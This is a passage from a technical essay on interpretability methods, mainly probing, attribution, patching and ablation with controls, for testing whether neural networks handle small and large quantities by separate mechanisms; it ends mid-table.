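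This explanation seems incomplete. At that significance level, chance should make about 1% of the units appear to respond to number, not 10%. The criterion probably contributed, because a unit passes only if the test finds no effect of the image set. With more images, the test detects smaller effects of dot size or spacing, so more units fail. Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name numbers, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images of each kind. But when they made the dots vary 50% more in size, no unit passed, even though the network still named 1, 2 and 4 with high accuracy. A strict search for selective units can therefore find none in a network that handles small numbers well.

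This robustness for small numbers is weak evidence of a separate mechanism, although Zhang and Wu saw it as encouraging. The network could only answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30, so the smallest numbers were the farthest apart in proportion, and a single estimator would also have done best on them.

Later searches took more precautions. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, then selected neurons on one part of the data and scored them on another. In every model, the best neuron's response correlated with the number at 0.68 to 0.98.

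When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by this linear correlation, all the top neurons were monotonic, meaning their response only rose or only fell as the number grew. This was inevitable because a neuron that responds most to 20, and equally less to numbers on either side, has a correlation close to zero. So they also ranked the neurons by how well a parabola fitted their tuning curves. Neurons with bell-shaped curves then appeared in every model and made up as much as 43% of the top 30. They were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and rare in the Qwen models. With only the linear ranking, Wu and colleagues would have concluded that language models have no value-tuned units.

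Fitting a parabola to a neuron's responses is a poor way to test for separate small-number and large-number mechanisms. Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as bell-shaped only if its parabola peaked between 5 and 36. A neuron might respond fully to 3, about 60% as strongly to 2 and 4, 14% as strongly to 1 and 5, and hardly at all to anything larger. Over the range from 1 to 40, its best-fitting parabola opens upward and has its lowest point near 26, so the neuron would not count as bell-shaped. The method would therefore miss neurons that a small-range mechanism might contain. It is safer to assume no shape, find each neuron's preferred number on half of the inputs, and check whether the other half gives the same one.

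A neuron tuned to 17 may respond only to the token "17". Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing each bell-shaped neuron's tuning curve for digits with its curve for number words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two curves correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for randomly chosen neurons. The bell-shaped neurons therefore seem to respond partly to numerical value. These results concern only written numbers, though, and the same neurons may play no part in counting the items in a list.

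Tuning curves show when a neuron is active, not whether later layers use its activity. When Wu and colleagues fixed the activation of single neurons that were highly selective for a concept such as Paris, the output got worse without turning towards the concept. Changing a whole direction in activation space did have the intended effect. A search neuron by neuron can thus overlook a quantity that many neurons represent together. (Value-tuned neurons also cause a separate problem in ablation experiments, where a single mechanism can look like two.)

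### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

The experimenter should choose components using one half of the inputs and test them on the other half, as with the border between the ranges. Suppose a network has 100,000 neurons, none of which distinguishes small numbers from large ones. If the experimenter scores every neuron on how differently it responds to the two, the highest score will by chance be more than four standard deviations above the average. On new inputs, that same neuron will on average show no difference.

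Wu and colleagues saw something similar with real neurons. In one model, the most selective neurons' responses to their concept and to other text differed by about 6 standard deviations. On data not used to select the neurons, the difference was about 2, and several concepts did worse than made-up ones.

The layer should also be chosen using some of the data and tested on the rest. In their experiments on adding a concept's direction to the activations, Wu and colleagues first set the layer and strength by hand. Across five Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed their checks, which made it look as if the largest models had lost the ability. When they instead chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested the others, 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75% passed.

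For quantities, it is best to split the inputs so that every number appears in both halves. Splitting by number would leave only two of the four small numbers for selecting components. The halves should also contain different words or different arrangements of dots, or the second half will repeat the first.

### Attribution scores

Attribution estimates how much the output would change if the experimenter replaced a component's activation. For a donor and a recipient input, the score is

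attribution = (a_donor − a_recipient) · ∂M/∂a

where a is the component's activation and M measures the answer. M might be the logit of the donor's number minus the logit of the recipient's number, a logit being the raw score that the network turns into a probability. The derivative ∂M/∂a, taken in the recipient run, is the gradient. It tells how fast M changes as a changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect of copying it is 1.2. The advantage over patching is speed, since two forward runs and one backward calculation give scores for all the components at once.

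The estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose a neuron affects the answer only when its activation exceeds 2. If its activation is 1 in the recipient run, the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though copying in an activation of 10 would change the answer a lot. The estimate is more reliable for small changes, which is another reason to compare 20 with 30 rather than 3 with 30. It is also inaccurate if another component would compensate for the change.

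Wu and colleagues used a version without a donor, in which they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's prediction error and averaged the absolute value. This amounts to comparing the neuron with zero. They looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, switched off the highest-ranking ones, and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences in each language. A test for a double dissociation between small and large quantities has the same design.

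Whether English appeared to have its own components in most models depended on how the neurons were ranked. With the first ranking, switching off the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while switching off the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on nine models, ranking neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. This time the English neurons had a significant specific effect in seven of the nine models, as did the Chinese neurons. They describe this as a reversal, though by these counts the asymmetry only disappears.

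Ranking neurons by activity can select different candidates than ranking them by their effect on the prediction. A neuron can be very active in English without affecting the prediction, and a less active one may affect it a lot. If a test of small and large quantities finds a dissociation in only one direction, the experimenter should therefore try a second ranking before concluding that the other range has no components of its own.

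Taking the absolute value also hides whether a component helps or harms. This is a serious problem here because some components affect large counts only by making the answer worse.

### Readable does not mean used

The clearest mismatch between what a probe can read and what a network uses comes from a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and computes its answer from an extra token, called CLS, that gathers information from the others. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained one to count 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles without error, then probed its tokens and patched their activations layer by layer.

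Huang and Chang took an object that appeared in two images, one with two objects and one with just that object. When they patched its token from the first image into the second in the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although a probe could read the count only weakly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token no longer changed the answer. The CLS token carried a readable count by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

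An experimenter who ablated the most readable object tokens would therefore have picked the ones that made no difference. The middle-layer tokens that do matter seem to carry partial information. For example, copying one object's token from an image of four objects into an image of one raised the answer to 2, not 4. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images but did not compare small counts with large ones.

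*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that a count can be decoded from a language model's activations even when the model outputs the wrong number. Five small models had to say how often "apple" occurred in a list of ten apples separated only by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest Qwen model answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe could predict the count almost perfectly from the first layer on.

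Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer came from. This method applies the network's final step to the vector from an earlier layer, which shows the number the network would favour if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in layer 14 of 16 changed the favoured number from 12 to 8. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a count that the model has represented correctly.

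The ablations support this better in Llama-3.2-3B than in Llama-3.2-1B. With the layer 14 MLP switched off, Llama-3.2-1B still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 apples, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. The logit lens had also shown 12 before this layer for every list of 8 to 15 apples that Venkatesh tested, so the information the probe read was not yet in a form that the output step could use. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average over lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. These answers are much closer to the true counts than those of the intact model, which answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12.

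The probe results come from only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and each added apple made the prompt longer, so a formula based on prompt length would have done just as well. The failure also depends on the format, since Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas separated them. An experimenter who used only space-separated lists could classify this MLP as a component for large quantities because of the missing commas rather than the large count.

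In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found a similar effect in two models with around 30 billion parameters. Suppressing parts of the late MLPs improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing accuracy on low counts. Suppressing a mechanism for large quantities should make answers about them worse, so this improvement is not evidence of such a mechanism, even though it was specific to the large range. The experimenter should therefore record the sign of every score and separate harmful components from helpful ones.

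A component that causes errors in one model may not do so in another. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B both tend to give an even number when the list has an odd length. In one set of lists, Qwen got every list of length 10 right but only 5% of those of length 11. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied a late MLP's output by −0.5. Across repeated splits of the wrong answers into halves, this corrected 20% of the held-out ones in Qwen and 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen it also made 182 correct answers wrong while correcting 84 wrong ones. Because of the bias toward even answers, the small and large ranges should each contain as many odd numbers as even ones. Otherwise, a difference between odd and even may be mistaken for a difference between small and large.

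### Counts that crowd together or seem to vanish

Bai and Mehrotra could still read the count from the activations of their two models when the answer was wrong. But when they averaged the activations for each count, neighbouring averages were 3 to 6 times closer for high counts than for low ones. They describe this as a geometric transition from well-separated small counts to compressed and unstable large ones.

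One compressed number line could produce crowding of the size that Bai and Mehrotra measured, so crowding alone does not require two mechanisms. Wu and colleagues derive how a network with a single number line of limited precision should space the numbers to distinguish common ones most reliably. The best position for n is the share of all numbers in the training data that are no larger than n. If a number's frequency is proportional to 1/n, this gives a logarithmic line with a constant Weber fraction. On such a line, the gap between 10 and 11 is about a third of the gap between 3 and 4, and the gap between 20 and 21 is about a sixth. A sudden change in the spacing at one count would be better evidence of a border, and finding one requires measuring the gap between every pair of neighbouring counts.

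Dai and Fan seem to disagree with these studies, because the exact count in their models disappeared from the activations at the list length where the answers went wrong. The results probably differ because Dai and Fan fitted their probes on lists that a model could count, then applied the same formula to longer ones. Ait Hou and colleagues trained their probe on the whole range from 3 to 15, including lists that the models got wrong. They report that their probe, too, works between the counts it was trained on but not beyond them.

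If the number line bends, a linear probe fitted to its first part will misread the rest, even though the count is still there. This may be happening in Dai and Fan's results, where the last-layer reading falls as the true count rises and so still depends on the count. To check, one can fit a new probe to half of the lists past the limit and test it on the other half, using mixed lists so that it can't rely on length. If the new probe succeeds, the count is still there in a different form. If it fails, the exact count has probably gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it.

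A probe that works on 1 to 4 and fails on 20 to 80 does not show that the network represents the two ranges separately, because a single curved number line would give the same result.

A different task can show whether a network still uses a quantity that it cannot name. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports experiments with images of Go boards, in which models failed to count quantities well beyond the range in the training data. Linear probes could still distinguish these quantities, and the models could compare them correctly. The correct comparisons show that the models use the quantities, which the probes alone can't show. The study places the failure at the step from quantity to number word.

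### Patching one head at a time

The most direct way to find candidate heads is to patch each one separately and see which ones change the answer. Che and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 784 attention heads in its language part. They made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. For each pair, they replaced one head's output with its output for the other image and measured how much the difference between the two answers' logits changed. They counted the 43 heads (5.5%) that scored above 0.05 as important.

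The length of the list depends on this threshold. Three heads in layer 26 score between 0.72 and 0.80, but the twentieth head in Che and colleagues' ranking scores 0.054, so a threshold of 0.06 would leave 19 heads from that ranking. They describe the scores as patching results in one place and ablation results in another. They also kept only positive scores, so a head that pushes the model away from the right answer, like the harmful MLPs above, would not be on the list. Because they patched one head at a time, they could also miss heads that can substitute for one another.

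Che and colleagues also compared two ways of translating each head's output into words to find out what the head contributes. One trains a separate translator for every head to reproduce the model's final answer. The other uses one translator per layer and passes each head's output through the model's own weights. On average, a head's top word matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time with separate translators and 15.7% with shared ones. Both methods identified the same three heads in layer 26, but the separate translators also made hundreds of others look relevant. A flexible translator, like a flexible probe, can produce the answer from information that the head does not pass on in that form.

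One of the 43 heads seems to respond to how hard the counting is. For one dot, its top decoded words include numbers, "no" and "unnecessary". For two or more dots, they are mostly digits, but at higher counts they also include Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible". This is the closest the study comes to finding a head that treats small and large sets differently, but the evidence comes from decoded words rather than separate patching scores.

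Che and colleagues used images of 1 to 10 dots and gave each head one score for all the pairs, without reporting scores by range. All 43 heads could matter for every count, or some could matter only for counts up to 4. Some may not be specific to number, because more than a third of the most important heads for counting also mattered in tasks that required other kinds of reasoning.

The same method would give a separate list of candidate components for each range if the experimenter patched pairs such as 2 and 3 separately from pairs such as 12 and 18. The large range should not go much higher in models of this kind. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model in the same study, gave the exact number for 35% of sets of 11 to 20 dots and came within one for 80%, so it clearly has some skill in that range. For sets of 21 to 30, it was exactly right 10.4% of the time and off by 2.49 on average, which is about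 the same as answering 25 every time (10% and 2.5).

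## Ablating components and scoring the result

The search for candidates produces two sets of components, S for small quantities and L for large ones. The experimenter then ablates each set separately and measures performance on both ranges each time, using inputs held out from the selection.

S and L should both be final before the first ablation. Any component in both belongs in a third set, and ablating that set should impair both ranges. S and L should have the same number of components, from similar layers, because ablating a larger set may do more harm regardless of which components it contains. Set size also affects how selective the damage looks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated neurons that mattered for one kind of task, then measured the drop in performance on other tasks of that kind and on different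 kinds of task. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 percentage points on tasks of the same kind and 1.2 on different kinds. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the damage was much less selective. It is best to choose a few set sizes in advance and report the results for all of them.

The experimenter also has to choose which tokens to ablate at. Ablating a head at every item makes ten times as many replacements in a list of 30 items as in a list of 3, and this alone may make the model do worse on the longer list. Ablating only at the last token before the answer avoids this problem but misses components that act at the item tokens. With mixed lists of equal length, in which only the number of targets varies, the experimenter can ablate at every item and make the same number of replacements for 3 targets as for 30.

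### Choosing a replacement value

Later layers need a value from every component, so ablating one means replacing its output with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can hurt the network's performance. Deletion removes information that the network needs, and only this effect shows what the component contributed. Spoofing adds false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network into a state that never occurred in training.

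Suppose ten identical components each carry a tenth of the number of items, and the network adds their values and rounds the sum. This network uses a single mechanism for all numbers. The table shows what happens when the experimenter replaces one component's value.

| Replacement | Sum and answer for 3 items | Sum and answer for 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0, "3" | 30.0, "30" |
| Zero | 2.7, "3" | 27.0, "27" |
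| Average over both ranges | 5.3, "5" | 29.6, "30" |
| Value from an input with 2 or 20 items | 2.9, "3" | 29.0, "29" |

When zero replaces the component's output, the component seems to matter only for 30. When the average replaces it, the component seems to matter only for 3. The average is about 26 items if half of the inputs show 1 to 4 items and half show 20 to 80. The component does the same job for both numbers, so the replacement values alone create these opposite results.

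Replacing a component's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input keeps it realistic but often inserts a specific wrong quantity. Counterfactual ablation uses an input that differs only in what the experimenter wants to remove, such as a list with 2 targets instead of 3, or 20 instead of 30. In the example, this lowers both sums by the same proportion, and both answers stay correct if the network can answer only in tens for large sets. However, the replacement still encodes roughly how many items there are, so the method can miss a component that only signals whether a set is small or large.

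Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[loss(output with the component set to a, original output)]

where E is the average over the inputs of the task. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant in it. Any extra harm from zero, the average or a random input's value is therefore spoofing.

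This extra harm can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from substituting the component's average value, and 17.7% of the loss from substituting its value on a random input. Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing completely, because every available value may convey some information to the later layers.

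When a test compares two ranges, the result also depends on the inputs used to fit the constant. A constant fitted to sets of 1 to 4 may encode a quantity of about 3, so the network would do well on small sets without the component. Fitting one constant to equal numbers of small and large inputs at least tests both ranges on the same ablated network. The experimenter can also fit a separate constant to each range, so that the ablated network performs as well on each as a constant allows. If ablating L still impairs only the large range, a badly chosen constant can't explain the result.

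Han and colleagues compared three replacement values for ablated neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. When they ablated neurons for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), accuracy on other formal-reasoning tasks fell by 32.9 points with counterfactual values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. The counterfactual values came from a problem with a different answer, so they steered the model towards a mistake instead of just withholding information. With all three replacements, accuracy fell about 9 to 13 times as much on these tasks as on other kinds of task. A dissociation between small and large quantities should also persist when the replacement value changes, though its size may change.

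### Random controls

An ablation can impair counting by disrupting the network's output in general. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how language models count targets in long texts, describes one attention head in an early layer whose ablation made the model's output repetitive for all 100 inputs. If L contained such a head, ablating L would make the network fail on large quantities, small quantities, and questions unrelated to number.

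The remedy is to ablate random sets of the same size as S, from the same layers, and measure both ranges again. If S impairs the small range more than any of 99 random sets does, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. An unrelated task of similar difficulty, such as copying a word from the list, is also a useful check.

The random components should have activations of similar size to those in S and L. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026) that some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and that even storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model. A search for neurons whose activity differs most between two kinds of input tends to select these large-valued neurons. Zeroing them does great damage whatever their function, but random sets will rarely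 include one.

Ablating two sets of equal size can do unequal damage, so the experimenter should also compare ablations of S and L that do about the same overall harm, and look at what kinds of mistakes each one causes. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared damage to MLPs and attention this way in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. In five language models with about a billion parameters each, they set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one part of a layer to zero, then classified the errors by the symptoms of human language disorders. Damage to MLPs caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, and damage to attention in 56.8%. But MLP damage led more often to vague or off-topic text, and attention damage more often to broken words and halting speech. This difference remained when they matched lesions for the total number of symptoms.

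An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret. Roll and colleagues ablated part of a single layer in a 7-billion-parameter model and found no detectable symptoms, probably because the rest of the network could compensate.

### Why losing one range is weak evidence

Large quantities are usually harder for a network even before ablation. For example, all the vision-language models in *NumerosityVLM* underestimated sets of more than 50 objects. According to *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), images with many objects also tend to be denser and more cluttered. A network that only just counts the objects in such images correctly will fail after slight damage of any kind.

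A single estimator can produce this result too. Suppose an ablation makes the estimator noisier, raising its Weber fraction from 0.04 to 0.06. If estimates are rounded to the nearest whole number, accuracy at 3 falls from nearly 100% to 99.5%, while accuracy at 10 falls from 79% to 60%. The ablated components would seem to belong to a large-range mechanism, although the estimator uses them for every number.

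Allowing only multiples of ten as answers for large sets removes this problem, because extra proportional noise then impairs 3 and 30 equally. If an ablation still impairs only 30, the cause must be something other than proportional noise, though it could still be clutter.

A more general check is to ablate increasingly large random sets of components and plot accuracy on small quantities against accuracy on large ones. General damage moves the network along a curve, usually with accuracy on large quantities falling first. An ablation that selectively affects one range moves the network off that curve. For example, random ablations that halve accuracy on large quantities might also lower accuracy on small ones by 10 points. If ablating a chosen set of components, L, halves accuracy on large quantities without lowering it on small ones, general damage is a poor explanation.

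An ablation that impairs the easier range and spares the harder one is better evidence, because general damage would do the opposite. But it doesn't show that large quantities have a mechanism of their own. The network might use one estimator for all quantities and an additional exact step for small ones. Any ablation that removed the network's ability to handle large quantities would then also affect the estimator that small ones use.

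### Percentage points can mislead

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 98% to 95% on small quantities and from 62% to 39% on large ones. The losses are 3 and 23 percentage points, which looks like strong selectivity. But the same amount of damage could have caused both. The log-odds of a correct answer are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the accuracy. On the small range they fall from 3.89 to 2.94, and on the large range from 0.49 to −0.45. Both losses are about 0.94.

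This can happen because a network answers correctly as long as the right number's logit exceeds every other number's by some margin, however small. The margin is usually wide for small sets but often narrow for large ones, so the same reduction changes many more answers for large sets. If the margins vary in the same way in both ranges and roughly follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution, an equal reduction produces an equal loss in the log-odds of a correct answer.

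Log-odds can also mislead. When the estimator's Weber fraction rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the log-odds fall by about 5.2 for a quantity of 3 and by 0.9 for a quantity of 10. The damage seems selective for small numbers when measured in log-odds and for large numbers when measured in percentage points, although the noise has increased by half for both. Which scale is fair depends on how the damage works, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out.

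With a language model, one can measure the margin directly on every input and see how far it falls. Comparing the two ablations within one range is safer still. If ablating S reduces performance on small sets more than ablating L does, and ablating L reduces performance on large sets more than ablating S does, no change of scale can reverse either comparison. A single ablation only allows its effect on 3 to be compared with its effect on 30, and a change of scale could reverse that comparison.

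### A damaged network that always answers "3"

Ablation can also leave a network giving the same answer to every input. A network that always answers "3" has lost its ability with both small and large quantities, but it still scores 100% on sets of three, 25% on average over 1 to 4, and 0% on 20 to 80. From these scores, it would seem to have kept some of its ability with small quantities, especially three, and lost all of its ability with large ones.

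A table of answers against true quantities exposes this. The three invented networks below have each lost something different.

| True quantity | Always "3" | Right a quarter of the time | One too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "3" | "1" in 25%, "100" in 75% | "2" |
| 2 | "3" | "2" in 25%, "100" in 75% | "3" |
| 3 | "3" | "3" in 25%, "100" in 75% | "4" |
| 4 | "3" | "4" in 25%, "100" in 75% | "5" |
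| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Information | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 2 bits |

The first network gives the same answer in every row, so its answers don't depend on the quantity. The second has the same accuracy but has kept part of its ability. The third is never right, so ranking the networks by accuracy alone would put it last, even though it distinguishes all four quantities and only maps them to the wrong numerals.

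The last row summarises each table in one figure, the information that the answers carry about the quantity:

I = Σ p(n, k) log₂ [p(n, k) / (p(n) p(k))]

where p(n, k) is the share of all trials on which the true quantity is n and the answer is k, and p(n) and p(k) are the overall shares of that quantity and that answer. Perfect answers about four equally frequent quantities carry 2 bits. With few inputs per quantity this estimate comes out too high, so the experimenter should shuffle the answers, calculate it again, and subtract the result.

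A preference for one answer can also be partial. If the damaged network answers "3" half of the time and is otherwise right, its accuracy is 100% at 3 and 50% at the other small quantities. When accuracy peaks at one number and the network also gives that number too often for other quantities, the pattern suggests a preference rather than a mechanism that survived the ablation.

### An invented result, scored in full

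Suppose a network has to report how many objects an image contains. The small range is 1, 2, 3 or 4 objects, and the large range is 10, 20, 30 or 40, where the network may answer only in tens. The experimenter tests each condition on 400 held-out images per range.

| Condition | Small range correct | Large range correct | Loss in log-odds, small | Loss in log-odds, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 71% | – | – |
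| Random sets, average | 97% | 69% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| S ablated | 71% | 68% | 3.00 | 0.14 |
| L ablated | 96% | 46% | 0.71 | 1.06 |

The experimenter first compares the two ablations within each range. On small sets, accuracy is 25 points lower without S than without L, with a margin of error of about 5 points. On large sets, it is 22 points lower without L than without S, with a margin of about 7. So S matters more for small sets and L for large ones, whichever scale the experimenter uses.

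The interaction between ablation and range combines these comparisons. In log-odds, it is the difference between S and L on small sets plus the reverse difference on large sets:

(3.18 − 0.90) + (0.75 − (−0.16)) = 3.20

The interaction's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.8, which excludes zero. But a large interaction does not prove a double dissociation. If ablating L had done nothing, the interaction would still have been about 2.9, because the effect of ablating S is so selective. The experimenter therefore has to examine each half of the dissociation separately.

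There is good evidence that S is specific to small quantities. Ablating S lowers the score by 27 points on the small range but only 3 on the large range, about as much as ablating random sets of components does there. General damage would have lowered the score on the large range first, because that range is harder.

The result for L is less certain. Ablating it lowers accuracy by 2 points on small sets and 25 on large ones, but the losses in log-odds are 0.71 and 1.06. The difference of about 0.34 has a margin of error of 0.9, because the small-range loss is calculated from only 8 errors in 400 sets before ablation and 16 after. Comparing L with the curve of random damage helps. Suppose ablating larger random sets of components also reduces accuracy on the large range to 46%, but leaves 87% on the small range. Ablating L leaves 96%, so it harms performance on small quantities less than random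 damage that is equally harmful on large ones.

Suppose that without S the network is right about 99% of single objects, 79% of pairs, 60% of threes and 47% of fours. Its wrong answers are usually off by one, and it doesn't default to the same answer each time. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would get these scores. It would also score 71% on 10, 20, 30 and 40 when answering in tens, as the intact network does. The simplest reading is that S makes small answers exact, and that without S the network uses an estimator that can handle any number.

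This result would meet the usual standard for a double dissociation, but it wouldn't prove that the network uses distinct mechanisms for small and large quantities, because some single mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The network also had to name large sets only in tens, so S might make all numbers exact even though the task requires exactness only for small sets.

### Dissociations between other abilities

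Clean dissociations do occur in language models, at least between very different tasks. Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they made pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used attribution to find the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer. Then they ablated these neurons while the model worked on a different task.

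Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on another by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. For language tasks, the loss was 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than 0.5 on the rest. Formal reasoning raises the same-domain average because its loss was 32.0 points and it includes 20 of the 46 tasks, which form about two thirds of all same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average same-domain loss is about 19 points. For social reasoning tasks, the loss was 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 on other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant.

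The design avoids two of the problems above. The models were about equally accurate in all four domains (81% to 85%), so it is unlikely that ablation affected one domain more just because that domain was harder. Han and colleagues also never tested the neurons on the task used to choose them, so a lucky selection cannot explain the result. They report no random controls, but neurons from the other domains serve a similar purpose because they were chosen by the same procedure and in the same numbers.

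Small and large quantities are much more alike than grammar and physics. Saying how many objects there are involves the same question, the same kind of input and the same kind of answer whether there are 3 or 30, and Han and colleagues would have put both in one domain. Their results show that ablation can find separate components in models of this size, but give little reason to expect separate components for small and large quantities.

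Hanna and colleagues found a less tidy picture. They compared tasks that concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with tasks that require reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task when the rest of the model receives activations from an input with a different answer. They measured a circuit's performance as

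F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_intact − m_corrupted)

where m is the model's preference for the right answer. If m is 4 in the intact model, −2 when the whole model receives the wrong activations, and 3.1 when only the circuit keeps the right ones, F is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached this value, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Two circuits for language-form tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, and a language-form circuit and one of the other circuits shared 11%, so this measure showed hardly any division between the two groups. Running each circuit on the other tasks showed a larger division. The median F was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between the others, but 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. All of these values are low, so even circuits from the same group usually could not do each other's tasks.

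The two studies may disagree partly because they counted different numbers of components. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, close to what Hanna and colleagues found for connections. The distinct neurons seem to be a small group at the top of the ranking, and a broader selection adds many that serve several tasks. Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, although MLPs alone did not explain all of the overlap.

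Overlap between circuits is therefore a poor test of whether a network uses distinct mechanisms for small and large quantities. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to shared only 43% of their connections. If the circuits for 3 and 30 shared 20%, they could easily still be two versions of one procedure. Running the small-range circuit on large quantities would be more informative. A circuit that can name 30 without having been chosen for it must contain much of what the large range needs. This test identifies components that are sufficient for a task, so it complements ablation, which identifies the necessary ones.

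### Ablation studies of counting

A brief search found no study of language models or vision networks that ablates one set of components for small quantities and another for large ones, then scores both ranges. Bai and Mehrotra come closest because they suppressed late MLPs and reported results for low and high counts separately, but the suppression improved performance on high counts rather than impairing it.

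*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* ablates heads that a model uses for counting but does not compare small and large counts. When the model answered without written reasoning, zeroing the four highest-ranked heads left 7% of final counts correct, compared with an average of 15% for control heads. When the model reasoned in writing, it named the next target correctly in 85.2% of cases without the top four heads and 93.2% without control heads. With eight heads removed, the figures were 68.2% and 77.3%. The chosen heads seem to matter, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 8 or 9 points more than removing the controls, on 100 inputs or fewer. Dividing the first experiment's inputs by quantity would not help much, because only seven answers were still correct after the ablation.

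## How one mechanism can produce a double dissociation

Even with every control in place, a clean double dissociation between small and large quantities would fit one of the rival explanations, in which a single procedure reads many value-tuned units.

Take six units that prefer 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The unit that prefers p responds to n items with strength

r(n) = exp(−(log₂ n − log₂ p)² / 2)

Each of the six tuning curves is 1 at its preferred number, 0.61 at half or twice that number, 0.14 at a quarter or four times, and 0.01 at an eighth or eight times. The curves are equally wide when measured in doublings, so their width in items grows with the preferred number. Number neurons in humans, monkeys and birds show the same widening, according to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*.

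When the network sees 2 items, the six responses add up to 2.36, and the first two units supply 1.61 of that. Setting those two units to zero therefore removes 68% of the response to 2 items, 30% of the response to 4 items, 6% for 8 items and 0.5% for 16 items. Setting the last two units to zero does the reverse, removing 68% of the response to 16 items and 0.5% of the response to 2 items.

The effect on the network's answers depends on how it converts the units' activity into an answer. Suppose it answers with the preferred number of the most active unit. With the first two units ablated, it answers "4" when shown 1 or 2 items, and still answers correctly for 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the last two ablated, it answers "8" when shown 16 or 32 items, and still answers correctly for the rest. An experimenter who tests 1 and 2 against 16 and 32 would find that each ablation reduces accuracy from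 100% to 0% on one range and does not change it on the other.

Random controls and a different scoring scale wouldn't expose the problem, because the damage really is selective. But the network uses one code for all quantities and one rule for reading it, so it would be a mistake to infer that it handles small and large quantities by separate mechanisms. The apparent border between them comes from a gap in the range of numbers the experimenter chose to test.

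### Sliding the ablated window

The remedy is to ablate a sliding window of units with neighbouring preferred numbers, testing every quantity at each position. The table gives each pair of units' share of the total response in the example.

| Units ablated | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 4 | Loss at 8 | Loss at 16 | Loss at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 92% | 68% | 30% | 6% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
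| 2 and 4 | 42% | 68% | 64% | 30% | 6% | 0.7% |
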